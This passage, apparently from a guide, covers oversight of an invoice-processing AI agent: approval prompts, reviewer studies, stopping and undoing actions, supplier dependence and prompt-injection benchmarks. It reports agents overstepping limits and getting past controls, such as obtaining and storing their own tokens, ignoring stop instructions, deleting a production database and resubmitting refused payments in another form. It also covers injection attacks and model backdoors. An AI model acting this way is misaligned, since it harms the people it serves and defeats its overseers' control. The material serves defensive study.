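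The invoice company has only one agent, but its sessions can affect each other in the same way. If every script uses the same workspace, a script processing a hostile invoice on Monday could leave a file that changes how the agent reconciles another supplier's invoice on Tuesday. To test for this, the company can have one session write a marker everywhere it can, including temporary folders, stored software packages and persistent memory, and then search for the marker in a new session. The new session should find it only in places the company meant the two to share.

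## Approval, interruption and undoing

A sandbox limits what the invoice agent's scripts can reach, but the company still has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. A clerk can approve every step, approve only a few, or just watch and intervene when something looks wrong. The more actions the company allows without approval, the more it relies on being able to stop the agent quickly and reverse what it did.

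### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level | How the clerk can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk processes the invoice and asks the agent for the contract price | The agent acts only when the clerk asks or accepts a suggestion |
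| 2 | Collaborator | The agent checks deliveries while the clerk settles a price dispute | Edit the plan or take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks whether this supplier usually sends corrections | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but stops before a payment or when it lacks a password | Approve or refuse at those points |
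| 5 | Observer | The agent pays invoices and the clerk reads the log | Switch the agent off |

The level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the company could run the newest model at level 1. But assigning an agent a single level can be misleading. With the pallet invoice, the agent was at level 4 for the payment and at level 5 for the e-mail to the supplier and the note in memory, which nobody approved.

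Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. A tester runs the agent alone, then gradually adds human help until the agent completes enough of its tasks. This measures how much help an agent needs but not how much supervision it should have, since an agent that pays fraudulent invoices without help would still rank as highly autonomous.

The operator usually sets the level of autonomy in the product's settings. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, has a Review mode and an Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends starting in Review for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that the operator always approves. The mode only determines whether the agent asks before acting, and the agent still needs permission to reach the resource.

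This advice fails if people always approve something because they have stopped reading it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. To check for this, the invoice company could include a few faulty test invoices in its trial period. If the clerk approves those too, a month of approvals is no reason to give the agent more autonomy.

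### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the invoice agent's. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report and then ask permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this last step hides the problem.

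They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
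| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction, stated what the action would do given the earlier steps, and linked that statement to the log. Most of the improvement came just from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

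For the false account number, a poor approval prompt would read "Pay €4,180 to the packaging supplier?" A better one would show that the payment goes to the account ending 4471, that this number comes from an e-mail of 3 March, and that the supplier list has a different account. The harness has to compile these details from its own records, not from the agent's summary. It should also request approval again if the account or amount changes after the clerk approves.

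Many approval prompts fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

The clerk also has to be able to refuse, which is hard if their bonus depends on the number of invoices paid by Friday. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output, and monitoring for low-quality approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way to finish the task after a denial. The payment tool should therefore block the refused invoice even if the agent resubmits it as two smaller payments.

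### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably safe, so the figure alone proves little about how carefully users read them. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

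Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). People caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review whatever the check let through would have added very little.

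Anthropic tested its own product just before making it the default, and the testers worked on a practice project where they had nothing to lose. People protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic still advises customers to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to review every action blocked 60 per cent of these seven. A second group, who reviewed only the actions that an automated reviewer found doubtful, blocked 54 per cent. The automated reviewer had referred all seven to this group, so the participants themselves approved every one that went ahead.

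A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 per cent. They mostly chose "ask me" and then said yes when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group.

People caught 76 per cent of bad requests in the best condition of Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of all requests were bad. They caught 60 per cent in Yan's, where seven in 18 were bad, and 14 per cent in Anthropic's, where there was one bad request per session. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may not be the only reason for the gap. But the invoice clerk, who might see one fraudulent invoice in a hundred, is most like Anthropic's testers.

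### Watching and interrupting

Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring, and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

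That interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data come mostly from programming, where a developer can often test a change and reverse it. Interrupting an agent is much less useful after it has done something hard to reverse, such as paying the wrong supplier. People may also overestimate how closely they are watching. In a small study of everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe lapses in their oversight but might not notice them as they happened.

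### What 50 hours of approval buys

Suppose the clerk approves three things for every invoice (the plan, the payment and any message to the supplier) and spends 30 seconds on each:

2,000 × 3 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours a month

If only 5 per cent of invoices go to the clerk, the cost is much lower:

100 × 3 × 30 seconds = 9,000 seconds = 2.5 hours a month

The company saves 47.5 hours and could spend some of them on better reviews. Reviewing each of the 100 invoices for five minutes would take a little over eight hours.

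The result then depends on which 100 invoices the clerk gets. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 are bad. A random 5 per cent would contain one on average. If the company instead selects invoices with a changed account, a price difference or an unfamiliar supplier, it might pick out 15 of the 20. A clerk who caught three-quarters of those would stop about 11, and nine would go through. A clerk who reviewed all 2,000 and caught bad ones at the rate in Anthropic's experiment would stop about three. These rates come from quite different tasks, but the example shows why fewer reviews can sometimes stop more fraud.

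Ordinary code should make the selection. If the model chose, a hostile e-mail could persuade it that an invoice was routine.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires. Sending every action to that reviewer was less safe than sending somewhat fewer. However, the best share to send was between 64 and 72 per cent on a deliberately difficult set of actions, so the simulation does not support a figure as low as 5 per cent. The company can defend 5 per cent only if other controls protect the remaining 1,900 invoices.

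| Risk in the invoices nobody reviews | Control that has to handle it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account | The payment tool compares the account with the supplier list | A false account that staff have added to the list |
| An inflated price or quantity | Code calculates the amount from the contract and warehouse records | An error in those records |
| Many small false payments | A daily limit on the total | Losses below the limit |
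| Contract prices in outgoing e-mail | Labels on the data and limits on who may receive it | Data with the wrong label |
| False notes in memory | Separate approval for notes on accounts, prices and contacts | A harmful note on some other subject |
| A problem that nobody foresaw | A random sample, checked after payment | Anything outside the sample |

### Microsoft's case for limits outside the agent

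Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe the Azure SRE Agent's first year in production in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system manually. They would put most limits in the runtime, the software and machines around the model, where the agent cannot alter them.

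Four incidents led them to this view, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub token expired, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and stored the new tokens for reuse.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It came across a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, marked as not to be used.
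- It shut down a virtual machine after three of the five required safety checks. The logging service had failed, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case.

Microsoft responded with four layers. The first runs code that the model writes in a small virtual machine, separate from the harness, with outgoing connections blocked by default. The second keeps real credentials outside that machine and gives a program inside it a substitute that works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The third is an independent guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. The fourth limits the agent's tools, memory and credentials to what the person making the request may use.

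The GitHub incident is a good argument for this approach. The researcher's involvement didn't prevent it, because completing a login seemed normal. Substitute credentials would have left the agent with nothing to store, however the researcher responded. Runtime limits also work as well on the 2,000th request as on the first.

The virtual machine incident is harder to prevent this way, because the agent had the authority to shut the machine down and used a valid route to do it. Stopping it required a judgement about missing evidence. That is the third layer's job, and Microsoft is still building it. In the meantime, the article says, the agent reads freely, every change waits for human approval, and deletions are blocked. (This is hard to square with the Autonomous mode in the product's documentation, unless the article is describing a stricter configuration.)

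Microsoft reports no figures on how many bad actions the layers stop or how many good ones they block. It admits to some gaps, now closed, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different channel. The article therefore makes a strong case for adding runtime limits but a weak one for removing reviewers. Microsoft itself keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

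A person can also get information that isn't available to an automated rule, for example by phoning a supplier about a new account. The invoice company should use code for any rejection that can be automated and save the clerk's time for such calls.

### Stopping an agent

Telling an agent to stop may not work, because the instruction is just more text for the model to interpret. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop. The stop control therefore belongs in the harness or the machine it runs on.

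Suppose the clerk discovers at 16:10 on a Friday that the invoice agent is paying duplicates, and the bank sends the day's payments at 16:30. The company has several things to do:

1. Stop the harness, with any scheduled jobs and helper agents, so that it makes no new requests.
2. Cancel the payments waiting at the bank. They will go out at 16:30 whether or not the agent is running, so a second person should start on this immediately.
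3. Revoke the agent's credentials for the bank, mail and databases, and look for any that it obtained by itself, as Microsoft's agent did.
4. Sort its recent actions into completed, not started and unknown.
5. Correct the records, then process a test invoice before restarting.

Revoking a credential blocks future requests but doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted. Some services also accept a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. The fourth step matters because an abrupt stop, like a crash, can leave it unclear whether a payment went through, and a clerk clearing the backlog on Monday might pay the invoice again.

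### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the exact state that existed before an action. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the operator must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A wrong delivery address in the supplier list meets all three conditions if the company kept the old address, can restore it, and has sent nothing to the wrong one. An e-mail that reveals a competitor's prices fails the third condition as soon as it arrives, and restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

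They rated 536 tools by how far an operator could reverse their effects and put 115, or 21 per cent, in the strictest of five classes. These are draft ratings, and a reviewer agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. Anthropic's February study judged 0.8 per cent of agents' actions irreversible. The two figures measure different things, since the first is a share of the tools available and the second is a share of the calls agents made, nearly half of them in software engineering. For an invoice agent that sent an e-mail at one step in eight, the irreversible share would be 12.5 per cent.

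| Action | While the company can still reverse it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Delete the draft or cancel the queued order | Ask the bank to recall the money, which may fail |
| E-mail | Hold it in an outbox for ten minutes | Send a correction, though the recipient keeps the information |
| Change to the supplier list | Restore the old entry | Trace every payment that used the new one |
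| Deletion of records | Cancel it during a waiting period | Restore a backup that the agent could not reach |

Restoring a backup can destroy work. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a complete backup erased legitimate edits made after the agent's mistake. If the agent damages the supplier list on Monday and staff add six suppliers by Thursday, restoring Sunday's backup will remove all six. As with memory, it is better to reverse only the affected entries.

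There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found rollback mechanisms of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects such as payments. A waiting period is often the cheapest substitute. For example, a company that holds each payment to a new account for 24 hours can cancel it during that time.

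### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a separate test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single API call to the hosting company, Railway, had removed the database and its volume-level backups. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that the deletion took nine seconds.

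Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It doesn't name the customer, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* does. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour waiting period, but those made through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once.

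An approval prompt might not have saved the database. The command showed that a storage volume would be deleted, but identified it only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for the test copy. No one could have reacted within nine seconds, either. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and a waiting period would have made the deletion easy to cancel.

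Railway recovered all the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to backups. PocketOS could not have recovered the data alone, because the backups it could see appeared to be gone. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. By Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, PocketOS could not undo the deletion. The invoice company should keep at least one backup that none of the agent's credentials can delete, and search the agent's machine for forgotten tokens before the agent finds them.

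## Who can change, read or withdraw each component

PocketOS got its database back because its hosting company held copies that PocketOS could not access. The invoice company also depends on suppliers. To find out how much, it has to ask who can inspect, change, stop and replace each component of its agent, and who can read that component's data.

| Component | Inspect | Change | Read its data | Stop | Replace |
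|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider; the company can only test its behaviour | The provider | The provider receives every prompt | The company; the provider | The company, if another model passes its tests |
| Harness | Anyone, since the code is public | The company; contributors, through updates | The company | The company | The company, with developers' time |
| Memory | The vendor; the company sees what the service returns | The agent; the vendor | The company; the vendor | The company; the vendor | The company, if the export is complete |
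| Knowledge store | The company | Purchasing staff | The company; the provider, for passages the agent retrieves | The company | The company |
| Tools | The company for its own; outside firms for the rest | Whoever maintains each tool | The company; whoever runs the tool | The company; the bank, for payments | Easy for a currency converter, slow for a bank connection |
| Sandbox | The company; the server's host, for the machine beneath it | The company; the host | The company; possibly the host | The company; the host | The company, on another host |
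| Logs | The company | The harness | The company; the provider may keep its own record of prompts | The company | The company, though nobody can recreate lost records |

The company can stop any part of the agent. The model provider, the memory vendor, the bank and the server's host can each stop the part they supply, perhaps without notice.

A contract settles only some of this. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act. The invoice company may legally own every note in its memory service, but it can't confirm by itself that a deleted note is gone. Other people own the copyright in most of the harness's code, but the company can read, alter and run it without asking them.

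### Eighteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who was calling Fable 5 about once a minute from a script, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later.

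The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall but complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. American customers lost the models too, so buying from a domestic supplier did not protect them. Using the same model through a second cloud service would not have helped either, because Anthropic also had to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms afterwards.

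The government lifted the controls after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned on 1 July. If the invoice agent had depended on Fable 5 with no substitute, the company would have had to process about 2,000 × 18/30 = 1,200 invoices by hand, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each.

The episode is a stronger reason for organisations to have a replacement model ready than to build their own, though Lin and colleagues cite it as a reason to build. The two models had been out for only three days, so few companies can have depended on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The error message that Willison received named one of these, Opus 4.8, as an alternative. An agent that could switch to it might have lost only minutes.

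Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and acknowledged that it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The invoice agent writes a script for many invoices, so two models could work on the same invoice. The harness should log which model answered each call so that people can explain why similar invoices were treated differently.

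Such orders can also create duties for customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies may have to control indirect access, through internal tools and autonomous agents, as well as direct logins. If a foreign employee's e-mail triggers a call to a controlled model, that call could count as an export.

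### When the customer distrusts the supplier

In September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

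The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

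Technically, the argument applies to any hosted model, because every provider can change what it serves. This can be a danger or a benefit, depending on the customer. A military customer may fear that a supplier will restrict the model during an operation. The invoice company benefits when the provider fixes a weakness for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, but an update can also change how the agent reads invoices. The company should at least find out whether its contract lets it stay on a fixed version, and for how long.

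### Hosted, rented or self-run

The company could reduce its provider's influence by running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers or rented ones.

| Question | Hosted model | Open weights on rented computers | Fully self-run stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the model? | The provider | The company, except for training data and methods that the developer keeps secret | The same |
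| Who can change it? | The provider | The company | The company |
| Who can read the prompts? | The company and the provider | The company, and possibly the host | The company |
| Who can withdraw it? | The provider, or a government with power over it | The host can stop the computers, but the company can move its copy | Nobody outside can do so remotely, though a law could forbid its use |
| Who installs security fixes? | The provider | The company for the software, the host for the machines | The company |

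Self-hosting secures continuity and confidentiality fairly well. A developer cannot take back a file that the company has already downloaded, and the company sets its own retention period for prompts and outputs. Lin and colleagues cite advice from the software company Palantir to insist on zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering a request. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, so customers could not have used the model with zero retention.

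The company would still know little about how the model was made, because developers of open-weight models often don't disclose their training data. Without that information, it can't check whether the data met its standards for licensing, privacy or quality. A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Lin and colleagues point out that disconnecting the model from the internet does not remove a backdoor, and that retraining that corrects the tested behaviours may leave others in place. For instance, a phrase on an invoice might make the model enter a false account number. The payment tool's check against the supplier list would stop that payment whoever hosted the model, so the company has good reason to build the check before buying servers.

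The company becomes responsible for fixing flaws in the software that runs the model. If it has retrained the model on its own invoices, it also has to repeat that work whenever it adopts a new release. A new release may not be available, because developers can make later versions proprietary or change the licence. Lin and colleagues warn that a company that relies on retraining each release could reach a dead end.

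The substitute may also be less capable or easier to attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, prompt injection succeeded far more often against some unprotected models than against others. A company that replaced a strong hosted model with a weaker one of its own could depend less on its supplier but lose some control over its agent.

A fully open model would remove most of the uncertainty about training, because the company could delete objectionable data and retrain the model. Lin and colleagues have shown this on a small scale by building a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, from public data. They did most of the work on a handful of graphics processors. The invoice company could use something similar to search its contracts. But Lin and colleagues call it unrealistic to compete with the leading laboratories in general reasoning, coding or financial analysis.

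### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

Buyers can compare suppliers' independence using the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which was written for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) reports that the Commission had awarded a contract worth €180 million to four providers by April 2026, and encourages private organisations to use the framework too.

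The framework rates a service on each of eight objectives, using Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. At SEAL-0, non-EU parties have exclusive control under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but non-EU parties keep indirect control. At SEAL-3, their control is marginal. SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies.

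The buyer also calculates a score out of 100:

score = Σ (points for objective *n* / maximum points for objective *n*) × weight of objective *n*

Suppose the invoice company applies this to its memory vendor in Lyon. The weights below are the Commission's, and the vendor's results are invented.

| Objective | What it covers | Weight | Vendor's share of points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
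| Strategic | Ownership, financing, survival if a supplier withdraws support | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Legal | Exposure to foreign laws and authorities | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Data and AI | Customer's control of encryption, proof of deletion, origin of AI models | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Operational | Ease of migration, local skills, documentation | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software, audit rights over suppliers | 20 | 50% | 10 |
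| Technology | Open standards and licences | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Security | Certification, monitoring, ability to patch independently | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Environment | Energy use, recycling, emissions | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Total | | 100 | | 67.5 |

If the vendor improved its handling of customers' data enough to earn full marks for that objective, its score would rise by 6 points, to 73.5. Raising its supply-chain result from 50 to 80 per cent, perhaps by buying servers made in Europe, would add the same 6 points. To a company worried about a false note in its agent's memory, proof of deletion matters far more than a European server, so the company should change the weights or read the individual results.

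The SEAL levels are harder to game. The implementation guidance for the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* sets a service's overall level at the lowest level it reaches on any objective, and the score serves only to rank services that meet the buyer's minimum. The Commission required SEAL-2 in its tender, and for data that includes the customer's control of encryption and a guarantee of deletion. A vendor that could not guarantee the deletion of a poisoned note would presumably fail, whatever its score. (A memory service normally has to read notes in order to search them, so a vendor without the keys might be unable to offer its usual product.)

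The guidance also states that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on existing supply chains for chips and other hardware. It reports that checking bidders' self-declarations took considerable effort. A small company would have even less capacity for such checks, so it has reason to rely on practical tests where it can.

### What the June 2026 package would change

On 3 June the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which has its own set of levels. It would create a single framework for the whole EU, partly because three foreign companies control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Nine days after the proposal, Anthropic switched off its models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that this gave the proposal more prominence than any policy paper could have.

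Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) summarises the four "Union assurance levels". With narrow exceptions, all cloud providers to the public sector would have to meet level 1, which would require them to keep their infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. Level 2 would add certification, staff in the EU and safeguards against interference by a foreign owner's government. Level 3 would exclude foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission had recognised their home country, and level 4 would exclude them altogether. National risk assessments would determine which public services need more than level 1.

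The Act is still a proposal, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. It has not changed the SEAL levels or the score, and buyers can still use them. If it passes, a provider with a high SEAL result would still have to qualify under the new criteria, because the two schemes measure somewhat different things. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) exclude hardware, while the existing framework gives the most weight to the supply chain, which includes hardware. Excluding hardware makes the top level easier to reach but does not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign chips.

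Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) criticises that omission and predicts that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on foreign providers. One reason it gives is that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" services involving the large American companies. Under the annexes, such a provider would have to show that a foreign state cannot disrupt the service or force it to apply sanctions. Anthropic publicly opposed an order but obeyed it within hours, so a promise from an American parent company would not be enough. A separate European operator with its own staff and copy of the software might be enough, but auditors would have to test whether it could run the service on its own.

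The annexes do offer private companies a good definition of effective control over software, which includes the ability to influence its technical evolution, maintenance priorities, security fixes and long-term continuity. By that standard, the invoice company has little control over its open-source harness if it only installs each update. It would gain control by employing someone who can fix the code when the project's maintainers don't.

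### How Chinese requirements differ

China's 自主可控 requirements put more weight on national origin. A harness written mostly by American volunteers would do badly under the CIIPA standard, which counts domestic components, even if the company using it understood every line. Under the European framework, its open licence would help in the technology category, because anyone may audit and modify the code, but its American origin would count against it in the supply chain category.

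Both schemes therefore reward local software, but the European one also covers migration, documentation, audits and proof of deletion. The closest Chinese equivalent is 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), whose definition includes users' control over their data and their freedom to choose another product.

### The case against full independence

Complete independence is probably out of reach for any single company and for most countries. Cruzes describes sovereignty as a spectrum that depends on which parts an operator controls locally and which dependencies it accepts. Even a self-run model depends on someone to supply chips, electricity and cooling. Public code doesn't solve this, because an organisation may lack the computers or expertise to rebuild what it can freely download, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

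Independence might also make the agent less safe. Some leading hosted models resist injected instructions better, and a two-person IT department would probably take longer than a large provider to install an urgent fix. Anthropic also says it worked with governments and outside testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, which the invoice company could not match. That testing is less relevant here, however, because much of it concerned users who want help with cyberattacks, which is not the company's problem.

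Supporters of self-hosting can reply that a large provider's failures affect all its customers at once, and customers can do nothing about them. A modest model that keeps working may be worth more to a hospital or an army than an excellent one that a foreign official can switch off. That seems right for services where even a day's interruption could cost lives. The invoice company can tolerate a short delay, and its most important protections, such as the account check and the payment limit, already run in its own code. It would do better to keep a strong hosted model and make sure it can leave the provider if necessary.

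### Exit tests

At levels 2 and 3, the proposed EU Act would require providers to document a migration plan for security-relevant software from foreign vendors, in case a vendor fails or its government imposes restrictions. The invoice company should rehearse its own migration plan, because a written plan can be wrong.

To test a change of model, the company can run a second model on 200 past invoices with known outcomes, including some with missing pallets or changed accounts, in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone. It then compares the payments, e-mails and memory entries with the correct ones. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, because a model that got 1.5 per cent of invoices wrong, or 30 a month, would still process 200 without an error about one time in 20. The company should also repeat its injection tests, because a defence that works with one model may fail with another,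 as the priority instruction did in the memory experiments by Xu and colleagues.

The second model should come from a different provider. If the company is mainly worried about government orders, that provider should also be under a different government, or the company should keep an open-weight model ready on a rented machine.

To test the memory service, the company starts with a full export, which must include each note's text, date, origin and change history, along with the records of what the agent derived from it. The embeddings used for searching are less important, because the company can regenerate them from the text and those from a different embedding model would be incompatible anyway. The company then loads the export into another service, asks both services the same questions, such as what the packaging supplier's account number is, and compares the entries they return. If the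 new copy has lost the mark showing that an old account number is invalid, the move has brought back an error that staff had already corrected.

The last test is to run without a supplier for a working day. In the test copy, the company blocks all connections to the supplier and revokes its credentials, then processes invoices as usual. The harness should switch to the substitute or pass the work to a clerk, without endless retries or half-finished payments. The test can expose dependencies missing from the contracts, such as a licence check at start-up. The company should also ask each supplier which other companies it relies on, as the Commission's guidance recommends. If the memory vendor summarises notes with the same hosted model that the agent uses, one government order could disable both the agent and its memory. To test for that, the company would have to block the model supplier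 and the memory vendor together.

Under the guidance, a SEAL-2 service can keep running after losing access to foreign technology but may no longer receive security patches. It may therefore become unsafe over time, so the company should decide in advance how long it would run an unpatched component, perhaps 30 days for the harness and less for anything that reads e-mail directly. A former supplier may also still hold years of notes on prices and bank accounts, so the contract should set a deletion date and require evidence of deletion. To limit what a supplier holds, the company should keep out of the agent's memory anything the agent can look up in the company's records.

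## Testing whether the controls hold

Exit tests show whether the invoice company can do without a supplier. The company also needs to know whether its controls stop attacks on a normal working day. To find out, someone has to attack the agent in the test copy of the system and record what it does.

### What to measure

Suppose the company reuses the 200 past invoices from its exit test and runs each one twice, once as it arrived and once with a hostile instruction added to the e-mail. The results below are invented.

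| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Task completion without an attack | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| False alarms, meaning genuine invoices that a filter stopped | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Task completion under attack | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Attack success rate | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The low attack success rate of 2 per cent understates how well an attacker could do by only delaying the company's payments, because the agent completed 18 fewer invoices under attack. The false alarms would also send about 100 genuine invoices a month to the clerk.

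An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new injection tests, cites an extreme case in which CaMeL let no attack through on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks. An assessor should therefore ask for all the measures from the same version of the agent with the same settings.

To measure false alarms properly, the company needs genuine invoices that resemble attacks, such as one from a supplier that has changed banks. *StepGuard* (2026) tests models that inspect each tool call before it runs, and records task completion along with attack success, so its results show when a guard blocks so much that tasks go unfinished.

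### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used to test CaMeL and FIDES, simulates four workplaces with data and working tools. It pairs each user task in a workplace with each of that workplace's attacker goals. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants money sent to another account. The test puts the attacker's text in a place where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will look.

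| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals in 2024 | Cases in 2024 | Cases in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
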